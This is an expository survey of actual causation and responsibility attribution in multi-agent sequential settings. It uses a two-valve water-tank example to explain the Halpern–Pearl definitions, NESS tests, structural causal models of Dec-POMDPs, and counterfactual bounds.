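# Actual causation and responsibility among agents that act over time and in groups

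## What it means to ask which agent caused a harm

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the particular events that brought it about, such as a flood and the opening of a valve. Philosophers and lawyers argued over it long before computer scientists did, but most people now start from a mathematical account that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed in 2001 and that has since been revised twice. Once the causes are known, responsibility attribution is the task of determining how much each agent contributed to the outcome. Finding causes and attributing responsibility both get harder when several agents act in turn, because each may react to what the others have done, and several actions may contribute to a harm without any one of them being strictly necessary for it.

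A water tank is enough to show the difficulty. The tank has two inlet valves. Controller A can open one of them, controller B can open the other, and a supervisor, C, can halt the flow. Write A = 1 if controller A opens its valve and A = 0 if it does not, and use B in the same way. H = 1 means that C halts the flow, and O = 1 means that the tank overflows. It overflows if at least one valve is open and C does not halt:

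O = (A or B) and not H

In version 1, A and B both open their valves and C does nothing. Either valve alone would have flooded the tank, a pattern the literature calls overdetermination. In version 2, B is a backup that opens its valve only if A has not, and C again does nothing. A opens its valve first and the tank overflows, while B's valve stays shut. This pattern is preemption, in which A's action floods the tank and also keeps B from taking the action that would have flooded it.

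A's defender can say that the tank would have overflowed without A. B's defender can say the same of B in version 1, and has a better defense in version 2, because B never touched its valve. C's defender can say that C opened nothing. All of these defenses are correct, even though the tank overflowed.

### Four questions about one overflow

Engineers with ten years of records may want to know what tends to cause overflows. This is a question about general causation, also called type causation. An investigator who arrives the morning after an overflow wants to know what caused that particular one, which is a question about actual causation, or token causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of general causation. Its examples of actual causation are that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his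 cancer and that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident.

The agent that causes most harms of a certain kind may have played no part in a particular one. Suppose that B's backup valve causes nine in ten of the plant's overflows. In version 2 the valve stayed shut, so an investigator who names B as the cause because of that statistic is mistaken. The statistic is still useful to whoever redesigns the tank, who should probably worry about the backup valve whatever happened last night. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a 2021 survey, distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking analysis, and loosely matches the first to debugging after the event and the second to system design.

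General causation is also better defined mathematically than actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that all existing frameworks of causality define general causation precisely, but that no one has found a universal definition of actual causation and some authors have stopped looking for one. Halpern knows of no way to prove that a definition is the "right" one, and hopes at best to show that it is useful.

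Agreeing on the causes of a harm does not settle how responsible each agent is, because responsibility comes in degrees and causation does not. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each vote is a cause of the victory on the Halpern–Pearl account. Yet Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, find it natural to hold each voter less responsible than if the result had been 6 to 5. Responsibility is also assigned to agents, whereas causes may be individual actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, look for causes among actions and then assign responsibility to agents, each of whom may have taken a dozen actions, only two of which were causes.

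Causal analysis does not settle who must answer for the overflow. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They note that Truman was plainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral verdict on his decision must also consider what else he could have done. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of who authorised that agent to act. If controller B is a program running under a service account that five teams in an organisation share, an investigator may prove beyond doubt that B opened the valve and still not know who authorised it. The law also considers negligence and liability, which come much later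 in the argument.

### The tank as a structural causal model

To answer any of these questions except the last, we need to work out what would have happened otherwise. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. The formula for O is one such equation, and we also need equations for the agents. Let U_A, U_B and U_H be the background factors that lead A to open, B to be ready to open, and C to halt. In both versions, A = U_A and H = U_H. In version 1, B = U_B. In version 2, B = (U_B and not A).

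The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, which runs in one direction and so distinguishes causes from effects. Open valves make the tank overflow, but if a burst pipe fills the tank instead, the equations don't make any valve open. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) makes the same comparison, using a forest fire instead of a flood.

The context is the set of values that the background factors took in the episode. Here U_A = 1, U_B = 1 and U_H = 0. If the equations contain no loops, each context yields exactly one solution, and solving for the variables in causal order gives what happened in the episode. Both versions of the tank have the same context and differ in one equation.

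An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value. The other equations and the context stay the same, and the downstream variables change accordingly.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for B | B = U_B | B = U_B and not A |
| What happened | A = 1, B = 1, H = 0, O = 1 | A = 1, B = 0, H = 0, O = 1 |
| Set A to 0 | B stays at 1, O = 1 | B changes to 1, O = 1 |
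| Set A and B to 0 | O = 0 | O = 0 |
| Set H to 1 | O = 0 | O = 0 |

If A had kept its valve shut, the tank would still have overflowed in both versions, in version 1 because B's valve was open anyway and in version 2 because B would have opened it in response. A's action is therefore a problem for the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the action. C's inaction is easier to handle, because doing nothing is the value H = 0 and changing H to 1 prevents the overflow.

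The choice of variables matters as much as the equations. If the modeller leaves H out, the model cannot count C as a cause, however negligent C was. Halpern (2014) does not think there is necessarily a right model, and he counts it as an advantage of his approach that people who disagree about a cause debate which model better describes the world. He says people do this all the time in informal and legal arguments. That seems a fair description, but it also means that a precise definition of causation can leave the original disagreement unresolved.

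### Agents that act over time

Four equations are enough for one overflow. For agents that act repeatedly, each seeing only part of the situation, the usual framework is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Triantafyllou and colleagues set it out, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set of states, which for the tank are the water level and the positions of the valves;
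- a set of agents, each with its own possible actions and observations;
- the probability of moving from one state to another, given what all the agents do at that step;
- the probability of each set of observations in each state (B may have a sensor on A's valve while C has only a level alarm);
- a starting distribution over states and a fixed number of time steps.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, possibly at random, based on what it knows. The information the policy uses at a given moment is the agent's information state, which can include the current reading, a summary of earlier ones, or the agent's own past actions. In version 2, B's policy is to open if A's valve is shut and otherwise to wait. On B's turn, its information state was "A's valve is open", so it waited. If A had held back, B's information state would have been "A's valve is shut", and B would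 have opened under the same policy. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode. In version 2, A opens, B waits, C lets the water run, and the tank overflows.

A Dec-POMDP alone does not determine what would have happened on a particular night. Suppose that B's valve jams one time in ten when B tries to open it. In version 2, B never tried. Whether the tank would have overflowed without A then depends on whether the valve would have jammed that night, and the Dec-POMDP gives only the probability. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a structural causal model. Each transition, observation, information state and action becomes a deterministic function of earlier variables and a noise term, and the noise terms together make up the context. Fixing the context settles whether the valve would jam if B tried to open it, so one can change A's action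 and work out what would have happened.

### Two meanings of "blame"

Papers in this field use the word "blame" for two quantities that have little to do with each other.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could expect to bear, given what it believed before acting. Degree of responsibility measures, from 0 to 1, how close an action came to making the difference to the outcome. Suppose controller A opens its valve with good grounds to think that B's valve will stay shut and that C will halt the flow nine times in ten. If C fails, the overflow depends entirely on A's action, so A's degree of responsibility is 1. If C succeeds, the tank does not overflow and the degree is 0. A's blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and it remains 0.1 even if B unexpectedly opens its valve too. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have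 believed may matter more in legal argument than what it did believe.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) scores each agent for its part in a shared loss. The loss is the return expected under the best joint policy minus the return expected under the policies the agents actually followed. If the loss for the tank's agents is 100, the scores for A, B and C add up to exactly 100 under some allocation rules, and to less or more under others. A's beliefs about C affect the scores only through A's policy. Because the loss is an average over everything that might happen under those policies, it need not concern any particular overflow. The expectations in Chockler and Halpern's account, by contrast, need not add up to any particular total.

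Below, *degree of blame* means the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, averaged over the situations it thought possible. *Blame share* means the part of a total that an allocation rule assigns to an agent.

### Who needs an answer, and what it has to contain

Operators mostly want to know what to fix. For teams of agents built on large language models, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) frames the task as finding the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction can reverse the failure. In version 1 of the tank, correcting only A's action or only B's does not reverse the failure. Only C's inaction qualifies, so neither of the agents that opened a valve is held responsible. That result may satisfy an operator looking for the cheapest repair, but it probably would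 not satisfy a court.

Regulators first ask whether the system contributed to the harm at all, which is a weaker question than which agent caused it. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The link can be indirect, as when a faulty medical analysis does harm only after a clinician acts on it, an example from the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance.

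Courts and insurers need more than a causal link. A court has to connect the harm to a party that can be held responsible for it, and what that party should have known may matter as much as what it did. An insurer has to decide whether its policy covers the loss and from whom it might recover the money. Both will want an attribution they can defend against someone who would benefit from a different result.

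To give a usable answer, an investigator should first specify the exact outcome. "The tank overflowed" and "the tank overflowed before midnight" can have different causes. In version 1, if one valve alone would have taken until morning to fill the tank, then A and B were each necessary for the flood before midnight. The investigator should also state the action, the alternative it was compared with, and what the other agents would have done in response. If the answer includes grades or shares, the investigator should name the rule that produced them, because another rule may give different numbers. The investigator should also identify an answerable party or say that the records do not reveal one.

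Sometimes no single agent caused the harm. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution fails: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, or the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions and has no decisive step. Better records help with the first two failures. In the third, they think one can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together.

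They recommend logging each agent's actions, messages, state changes and relevant context, under identifiers that distinguish one running copy of an agent from another. The context is easy to leave out. A log of valve positions from version 2 shows A open and B shut. The log would look the same if B had been switched off for the night, but then the outcome would have depended on A's action.

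## Rebuilding the episode as a causal model

A log records what the agents did. To learn what would have happened if one of them had acted differently, an investigator has to turn the log into a model and run it again with that action changed. There are six steps:

1. State the outcome as a yes-or-no condition on the record.
2. Choose the variables, including required actions that nobody took.
3. Write an equation for each variable.
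4. Infer the noise from what happened.
5. Set the action in question to a different value.
6. Recompute everything downstream with the same noise.

Pearl calls the last three steps abduction, action and prediction. Steps 5 and 6 are mechanical, so investigators are more likely to disagree about the variables or the noise.

### The outcome and the variables

Triantafyllou and colleagues accept as an outcome any condition built from recorded values with "and", "or" and "not", such as "the tank overflowed by step 60". An outcome like "the controllers performed badly" first needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change whose actions were necessary for it. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, A pours in 110 and B pours in 40, so 50 litres spill. B's water was not necessary for the outcome "water spilled", because A's alone would have overflowed the tank. It was necessary for "more than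 20 litres spilled", because only 10 litres would have spilled without it. It is therefore safer to fix the condition before anyone knows whom it implicates.

Omissions need variables too, as C's inaction did. A Dec-POMDP has an action variable for every agent at every step, but only for the agents and actions that the modeller listed. If a maintenance engineer was supposed to test the level alarm that afternoon and did not, the model needs a variable for the test, with the value 0. No model can include everything that nobody did, so it is sensible to look for these variables in the procedures, contracts and job descriptions that required someone to act.

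Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, work through a case of this kind. An insurer wrongly refused to pay for a woman's routine breast scans, she died of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the scans had gone ahead. Their model has a variable for each period that equals 0 if the insurer covered the scan and 1 if it refused. The variable for the scan result has a separate value for "no scan took place". To assess the effect of the omission, one sets the coverage variable to 0 in every period and recomputes the probability that she would have lived.

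### Equations for agents that act over time

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) showed that any partially observable decision process with a single agent and a given policy can be written as a structural causal model. For example, B's valve jams one time in ten, so let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the valve jam whenever U is below 0.1.

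Triantafyllou and colleagues extend the result to several agents. For agent j at step t, their equations are:

- s_t = g_s(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, U_s): the state depends on the previous state, on what all the agents did in it, and on noise.
- o_t = g_o(s_t, U_o): the agents' observations depend on the state and on noise, such as a faulty sensor.
- m_{j,t} = g_m(m_{j,t−1}, a_{j,t−1}, o_{j,t}, U_m): the agent's information state depends on its previous information state, its own last action, its new observation and noise.
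- a_{j,t} = g_a(m_{j,t}, U_a): the agent's action depends on its information state and on noise, which matters if the policy is random.

Each equation has a new noise term at each step. The agents' policies are in g_a and stay fixed when the investigator changes an action. In version 2 of the tank, setting A's first action to "shut" replaces one equation, for one agent at one step, and the remaining equations determine B's decision to open. The investigator can also replace a whole policy, as Buesing and colleagues do, to ask what would have happened that night with a different controller.

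### What the record reveals about the noise

Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the context is fully known, but a real investigator can usually infer only some of it from the record. In version 2, B never tried its valve, so the chance of a jam stays at one in ten, and without A's action the tank would have overflowed with probability 0.9. If the agents are programs and the log includes their random seeds, the investigator may know the noise in their choices exactly and still not know whether the valve would have jammed.

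The outcome is sometimes strong evidence about the noise. Haugh and Singal compare two patients whose insurer denied them scans. The first died with her cancer still undiagnosed, which in their model has a probability of about 0.15 per period once the cancer is invasive. Doctors found and treated the second patient's cancer, but she died anyway, which has a probability of only about 0.01. Such an unlikely death suggests an aggressive cancer that earlier scans would probably not have stopped. Someone who skipped this inference and simulated new patients with full coverage would get the same answer for both women.

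### Why transition probabilities are not enough

An investigator who knows every probability exactly may still be unable to say what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose A has to top up the tank and can open its valve quickly or slowly. In both past records and controlled trials, the tank overflows half the time either way. Last night A opened the valve quickly and the tank overflowed. The probabilities don't settle whether it would have overflowed if A had opened the valve slowly.

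Let U be a fair coin toss that comes out 0 or 1. Here are two models:

| | Valve opened quickly | Valve opened slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise, U = 1 | overflow | overflow |
| Shared noise, U = 0 | no overflow | no overflow |
| Opposed noise, U = 1 | overflow | no overflow |
| Opposed noise, U = 0 | no overflow | overflow |

The tank overflowed after A opened the valve quickly, so U was 1 in either model. If A had opened it slowly, the tank would still have overflowed in the model with shared noise, but not in the one with opposed noise. Both models give a 0.5 probability of overflow for each action, and more nights of data would not distinguish them, because nobody can open the same valve both quickly and slowly on the same night.

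The shared-noise model is right if the tank has one drain and it is blocked on half of all nights. The opposed-noise model is right if a fast flow needs one drain, a slow flow needs another, and exactly one of them is blocked each night. Records of valves and overflows cannot show which model is right. An engineer could perhaps find out by inspecting the drains, but the condition of the drains would then become a new variable in the model.

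The two models also give the same averages. Buesing and colleagues prove that averaging the counterfactual answers over all episodes drawn from a model gives that model's ordinary prediction for the changed action or policy. In the example, both models predict overflows on half of all nights if A always opens slowly. Such averages are enough for Buesing and colleagues, who want to evaluate and train policies, but they don't help determine what caused last night's overflow.

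### The Gumbel-Max model

The usual solution is to assume a particular form for the noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) first shows how arbitrary the choice can be. In its example, a system has four possible next states, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. State 2 occurred. One simple model lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the state whose segment contains a random number. The alternative action would have led to state 3 if the segments come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to state 4 if they come in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. State 3 is an odd answer because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before.

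To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that they call counterfactual stability. Suppose that outcome i occurred. Write p for probabilities under the action taken and p′ for probabilities under the alternative. A different outcome j could have occurred under the alternative only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

In words, j must have gained more than i in relative terms. In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. State 3 is therefore impossible, and the alternative action would have led to either state 2 again or state 4.

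The Gumbel-Max model satisfies this condition. Each possible outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random draw from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, one generates many sets of random draws, keeps the sets that produce the actual outcome, adds them to the log-probabilities under the alternative action, and counts how often each outcome has the highest score. In the four-state example, state 2 would have occurred again about 77 percent of the time and state 4 the rest.

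This method gives a definite probability for any process with discrete states and known transition probabilities, and it needs no new data. Triantafyllou and colleagues use it in their experiments partly for this reason. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-Max model from any other that reproduces the same probabilities. For the quick and slow valve, all the ratios equal 1, so counterfactual stability implies that the tank would have overflowed anyway. A's defense would then depend entirely on an assumption that no record of valves and overflows can test.

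Counterfactual stability can also give strange answers. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment that changes the probabilities of a bad, better and best result from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A patient went untreated and had the "better" result. The assumption allows the answer that treatment would have given her the bad result, because treatment leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged and reduces the probability of "better" by a third. It allows this even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse.

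Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object to a different result. In their example, a system could have moved to a certain state but did not. Under the alternative, that state has a probability of 0.6, but the Gumbel-Max model raises it to 0.65 given what happened. They argue that an outcome should not become more likely in the counterfactual case because it was possible and did not occur, and they add a condition that rules this out.

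Counterfactual stability does not single out the Gumbel-Max model either. Oberst and Sontag left open whether another model could satisfy it, and Haugh and Singal showed that others do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that the Gumbel-Max model is unique if we also assume, roughly, that each option has a fixed score, independent noise is added to each score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. That may fairly describe how a language model picks its next word, but it is hard to see why a jammed valve would work that way. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) proposes a wider family of models and chooses among them by a numerical criterion, such as the lowest variance in the estimated effects. Low variance is useful for training a policy, but it is not evidence about what would have happened to the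 tank.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

The alternative is to compute the highest and lowest answers that any model consistent with the probabilities could give. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) provides a general method, and Lally and colleagues derive simple formulas for Markov decision processes. Let p be the probability of harm under the action taken and q its probability under the alternative. If harm occurred, and one makes no further assumptions, the probability that it would have occurred anyway lies between

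max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p)

For the quick and slow valve, p and q are both 0.5 and the bounds are 0 and 1, so we can't infer anything about last night from the probabilities. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the bounds are about 0.11 and 0.22, so the alternative action would have prevented the harm with a probability between 0.78 and 0.89, whatever the noise is like. Transition probabilities can support a claim about one episode if they differ enough between the two actions.

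Wide bounds compound over many steps. Lally and colleagues measured the average width of their bounds on single transitions in several simulated environments. In a grid-navigation task with fairly predictable moves, the average width was 0.10 without extra assumptions and 0.08 with both counterfactual stability and their own condition. In a noisier version of the task, the figures were 0.65 and 0.55. Lally and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that their assumptions do not exclude too many models. The differences also suggest that someone investigating an episode in a noisy environment cannot expect these assumptions to help much.

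*A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that such assumptions can often tighten bounds considerably. Whether they help may depend on which bound one needs. For the patient who died undiagnosed, Haugh and Singal added counterfactual stability and, separately, the assumption that better care never leads to a worse result. Neither raised the lower bound on the probability that scans would have saved her, which is the bound a family needs if it has to prove that she would probably have lived.

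Statisticians have criticized quantities of this kind since at least 2000 because data do not determine them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) treats this as a central criticism and notes that one can always compute bounds, but that they may be too wide to support a decision, especially with many possible actions. Even wide bounds show how much the data leave undetermined, so an investigator who reports a Gumbel-Max figure should probably report the bounds next to it.

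### How the choice of variables can change the verdict

Even in a model with no chance at all, the variables can decide who counts as a cause. Suppose that both valves open, as in version 1, but A's pipe is shorter and A's water fills the tank before B's water arrives. With only A, B, H and O, the model is identical to version 1. A and B are interchangeable in its equations, so no test based on those equations alone can tell them apart. Now let F_A = 1 if A's water fills the tank and F_B = 1 if B's water does:

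F_A = A

F_B = B and not F_A

O = (F_A or F_B) and not H

The overflow depends on A, B and H as before, but now F_A = 1 and F_B = 0. On the but-for test, neither controller is a cause in either model. However, an investigator can now hold F_B at its recorded value of 0 and shut A's valve, and the tank does not overflow. Holding F_A at its recorded value of 1 and shutting B's valve changes nothing. On a test that permits holding variables at their recorded values, A's action is therefore a cause and B's is not. The standard example in philosophy, due to Ned Hall, has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first.

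Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, suggests checking for a missing variable by telling a second story that fits the same equations. If people would name a different cause in the second story, the model needs more detail. He applies this check to five published examples in which his definition seemed to give the wrong answer. In four, he adds variables that describe how the cause worked, and in the fifth he reconsiders which variables to take as given.

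Halpern proves that the same event can alternate forever between being a cause and not being one as one keeps adding variables, even if each addition preserves all the original relationships. But this requires the new variables to take abnormal values. If one ignores hypothetical situations less normal than what actually happened, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. A finding that B's action was *not* a cause is then more secure than a finding that it was, provided that people agree on what is normal.

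In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that the equations are objective once the variables are chosen. An engineer may blame a traffic accident on the design of the road, while a sociologist blames the pub beside the road, and both answers are reasonable. Halpern and Hitchcock add that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to justify the model, and that the other side needs to know what counts as a fair objection to it. *Causes and Explanations*, which sets out Halpern and Pearl's account, offers no general theory of how to choose variables. One practical test is to add the variables each party would want and check whether the verdict changes.

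This only works if someone thinks of the right variable. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 hospital patients with sepsis and hid blood glucose and diabetes from the model. According to the model, about 10 percent of the patients died but would probably have lived under a new treatment policy. The new policy was actually worse than the old one. It would have stopped treating one patient while her glucose was dangerously low, but the model predicted a quick discharge because the vital signs it included were normal. A doctor with her chart could have caught the mistake. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) recommends that every causal model come with a clear rationale and, ideally, peer review. The reviewers of the tank model should include someone who knows the plumbing.

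## Testing whether an action was an actual cause

An investigator who has a model of the episode can apply the but-for test by changing the action in the model and checking whether the harm still occurs. Halpern and Hitchcock call this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis defended a version of it in 1973.

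The test gives the wrong result in both versions of the tank example. Neither controller's action was necessary for the overflow, so the test counts neither as a cause. It counts only supervisor C's failure to halt the flow, although C let no water in.

Halpern proves that any single action that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. An investigator can therefore start with this test and use the harder tests only on actions that fail it, since those may still be causes.

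### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different test, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright later developed in detail. As Halpern (2014) states it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that event.

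In version 1, "A opens" and "C does not halt" are together sufficient for an overflow, but C's inaction alone is not, so A's action is a cause. The same argument with "B opens" shows that B's action is also a cause. In version 2, A's action is again a cause. It no longer matters that the tank would have overflowed without A, because A's action only has to be necessary to one sufficient set. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright calls this weak necessity and contrasts it with the strong necessity of the but-for test.

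Halpern objects that the test badly needs a definition of "sufficient". In Version 2, for example, if B stands ready and C does not halt, the tank will overflow whatever A does. Those two facts seem to form a sufficient set, and B's readiness is a necessary element of it. B would then be a cause of the overflow even though its valve never moved. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* avoids this by defining sufficiency within a single causal law, which for the tank is a single equation. The equation for the overflow contains the valve positions but not B's readiness, and B's valve was shut, so B is not a cause.

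Under weak necessity, odd things can still count as causes. Suppose a diverter sends water into the tank from either a left or a right pipe, and both pipes are running. Someone sets the diverter to the left. The left setting and the running left pipe form a sufficient set, so the setting is a cause of the overflow, even though the right setting would also have made the tank overflow.

### The three Halpern–Pearl definitions

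Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test and apply it under a contingency, in which the investigator holds some other variables at stated values. Their definitions each have three clauses and differ only in the second. Let X be one or more actions, x what the agents actually did, and φ the outcome.

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** φ depends on X under a permitted contingency.
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

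AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, then so did dropping the match and sneezing.

In the original definition, which Halpern and Pearl (2001) gave in *Causes and Explanations*, the investigator divides the model's variables into two groups. Z contains X and whatever lies on the route from X to the outcome, and W contains everything else. AC2 holds if there is an alternative value x′ and a setting w of the variables in W such that:

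- **AC2(a):** with X set to x′ and W set to w, φ does not occur;
- **AC2(b):** with X at x and W set to w, φ occurs, even if the investigator also resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

The setting w may be contrary to fact. In version 1, the investigator can imagine B's valve shut, and the overflow then depends on A's action. So A's action is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning, so is B's.

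AC2(b) limits what the investigator can do with such settings. In version 2, we can give B's readiness its own variable R, so that B = (R and not A). If the investigator imagines A's valve shut, the overflow depends on R. But AC2(b) requires that the tank still overflow when the investigator returns B's valve to its actual position, which was shut. With both valves shut, the tank does not overflow, so B's readiness is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same argument to clear a backup assassin who would have poisoned a drink if the first assassin had not.

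In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which this protection is too weak. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third person loads and fires his own:

D = (L and S) or G

The first person loads the gun (L = 1), the second does not shoot it (S = 0), and the third kills the prisoner (G = 1). Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because the death would depend on the loading if the second person shot and the third did not.

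Halpern and Pearl (2005) responded in the journal version of their paper by strengthening AC2(b). The outcome must now also still occur if the investigator makes only some of the changes in w and leaves the other variables in W alone. In the gun case, if the third person does not shoot and nothing else changes, the prisoner lives even with the first gun loaded, so loading it is not a cause.

Brad Weslake later gave another counterexample, a lamp with three switches that can each be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches match. The first is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the first seems to have nothing to do with the light. But if the investigator imagines the second switch at 1, moving the first to 0 would turn the lamp off, so the first switch is a cause under both definitions.

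Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem in elections. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes. The investigator can then imagine eight of the winner's supporters voting for the third candidate, making the result 9–2–8. If one of the two dissenters then switches to the third candidate, this creates a 9–9 tie, so the victory depends on that dissenter's vote.

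Halpern's modified definition of 2015 removes the imagined values altogether. There must be a set of variables W and an alternative x′ such that:

- **AC2(aᵐ):** with X set to x′ and W held at the values it actually had, φ does not occur.

AC2(b) is no longer necessary, because it holds automatically when W keeps its actual values. In the lamp case, the investigator may not move the second switch, so the first has no effect. In the election, the dissenters are not causes, whether or not there is a third candidate. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts this version and justifies the restriction on the grounds that a contingency that never occurred should not be enough to make something a cause.

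The modified definition is also stricter. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both earlier definitions, but the lamp example shows that the converse is false.

### The modified definition applied to the tank

In version 1, C's inaction is a cause by itself, because the tank does not overflow if H = 1. A's action is not a cause by itself, because B's valve is still open if the investigator shuts A's, and holding B and H at their actual values cannot change that. B's action fails for the same reason. Shutting both valves prevents the overflow, so A's and B's actions together satisfy AC2. Neither action satisfies AC2 alone, so the pair also satisfies AC3 and is a joint cause.

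In version 2, the investigator shuts A's valve and holds B's valve shut, its actual position. The tank does not overflow, so A's action is a cause by itself. The witness consists of A's changed action and B's fixed one. C's inaction is again a cause.

Under Halpern's definition, A is a cause by itself when B was waiting in reserve, but only part of a cause when B acted too. This may seem strange, but Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his definition. He also sees an advantage in distinguishing cases where either action is sufficient from cases where both are necessary. The earlier definitions call each action a cause in both kinds of case.

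Adding variables to a model can turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose the model of version 1 has separate variables for an overflow with only A's valve open, with only B's open, and with both open. In the actual overflow, both were open. If the investigator holds the first two variables at 0 and shuts A's valve, the tank does not overflow. A's action is now a cause by itself, and so is B's. Halpern, who gives this example with lightning and a match, considers the result reasonable because someone who includes these variables evidently cares how the overflow happened.

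His next example is harder to accept. Add only one of the variables, P_B = (B and not A), which equals 1 when B's valve alone is open:

O = (A or P_B) and not H

The investigator can hold P_B at 0 and shut A's valve, so A's action is a cause, but B's action is not even part of one. Halpern defends this result too, on the ground that choosing this model shows an interest only in whether A was involved. Yet adding P_B means B's action no longer has the same causal status as A's, even though nothing about the valves has changed. An investigator should probably reject a variable like P_B unless the model has a matching one for A or the two valves work differently.

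### When both agents act and one gets there first

Version 2 is early preemption, in which the first action keeps the backup from acting. In late preemption, both agents act, and one finishes before the other can have any effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock reaches it first.

One way to distinguish Suzy from Billy is to add variables for whose rock hits, as with F_A and F_B for the water. A critic could complain that "Suzy's rock hits" already contains the answer. Halpern and Pearl therefore also give a model whose equations never mention who threw. At each time t:

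hit_t = thrown_t and not broken_{t−1}

broken_t = broken_{t−1} or hit_t

Suzy throws at time 1, Billy throws at time 2, and nobody throws at time 3. The bottle breaks at time 1, so hit_2 = 0. To test Suzy's throw under the modified definition, the investigator holds hit_2 at 0 and removes the throw at time 1. Nothing then hits the bottle and it is intact at time 3, so Suzy's throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, the investigator removes the throw at time 2. The bottle is still broken at time 3, whichever variables are held at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

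Lewis's solution to preemption also fails in this case. He looked for a chain of events in which each event depends on the one before. Whether the bottle is broken at time 2 does not depend on whether it is broken at time 1, because Billy would have broken it at time 2 anyway. The chain therefore has a gap, even though Suzy plainly broke the bottle.

According to Halpern and Pearl, the model needs some variable whose value depends on which agent was the cause. This variable need not be a time stamp. In a shooting, it may be the side on which the bullet entered. For agents in a Dec-POMDP, it can be the state at each step, if the steps are short enough. If the plant records the water level once an hour and both streams arrive within the same hour, the investigator has only the equations of version 1, which give a joint cause.

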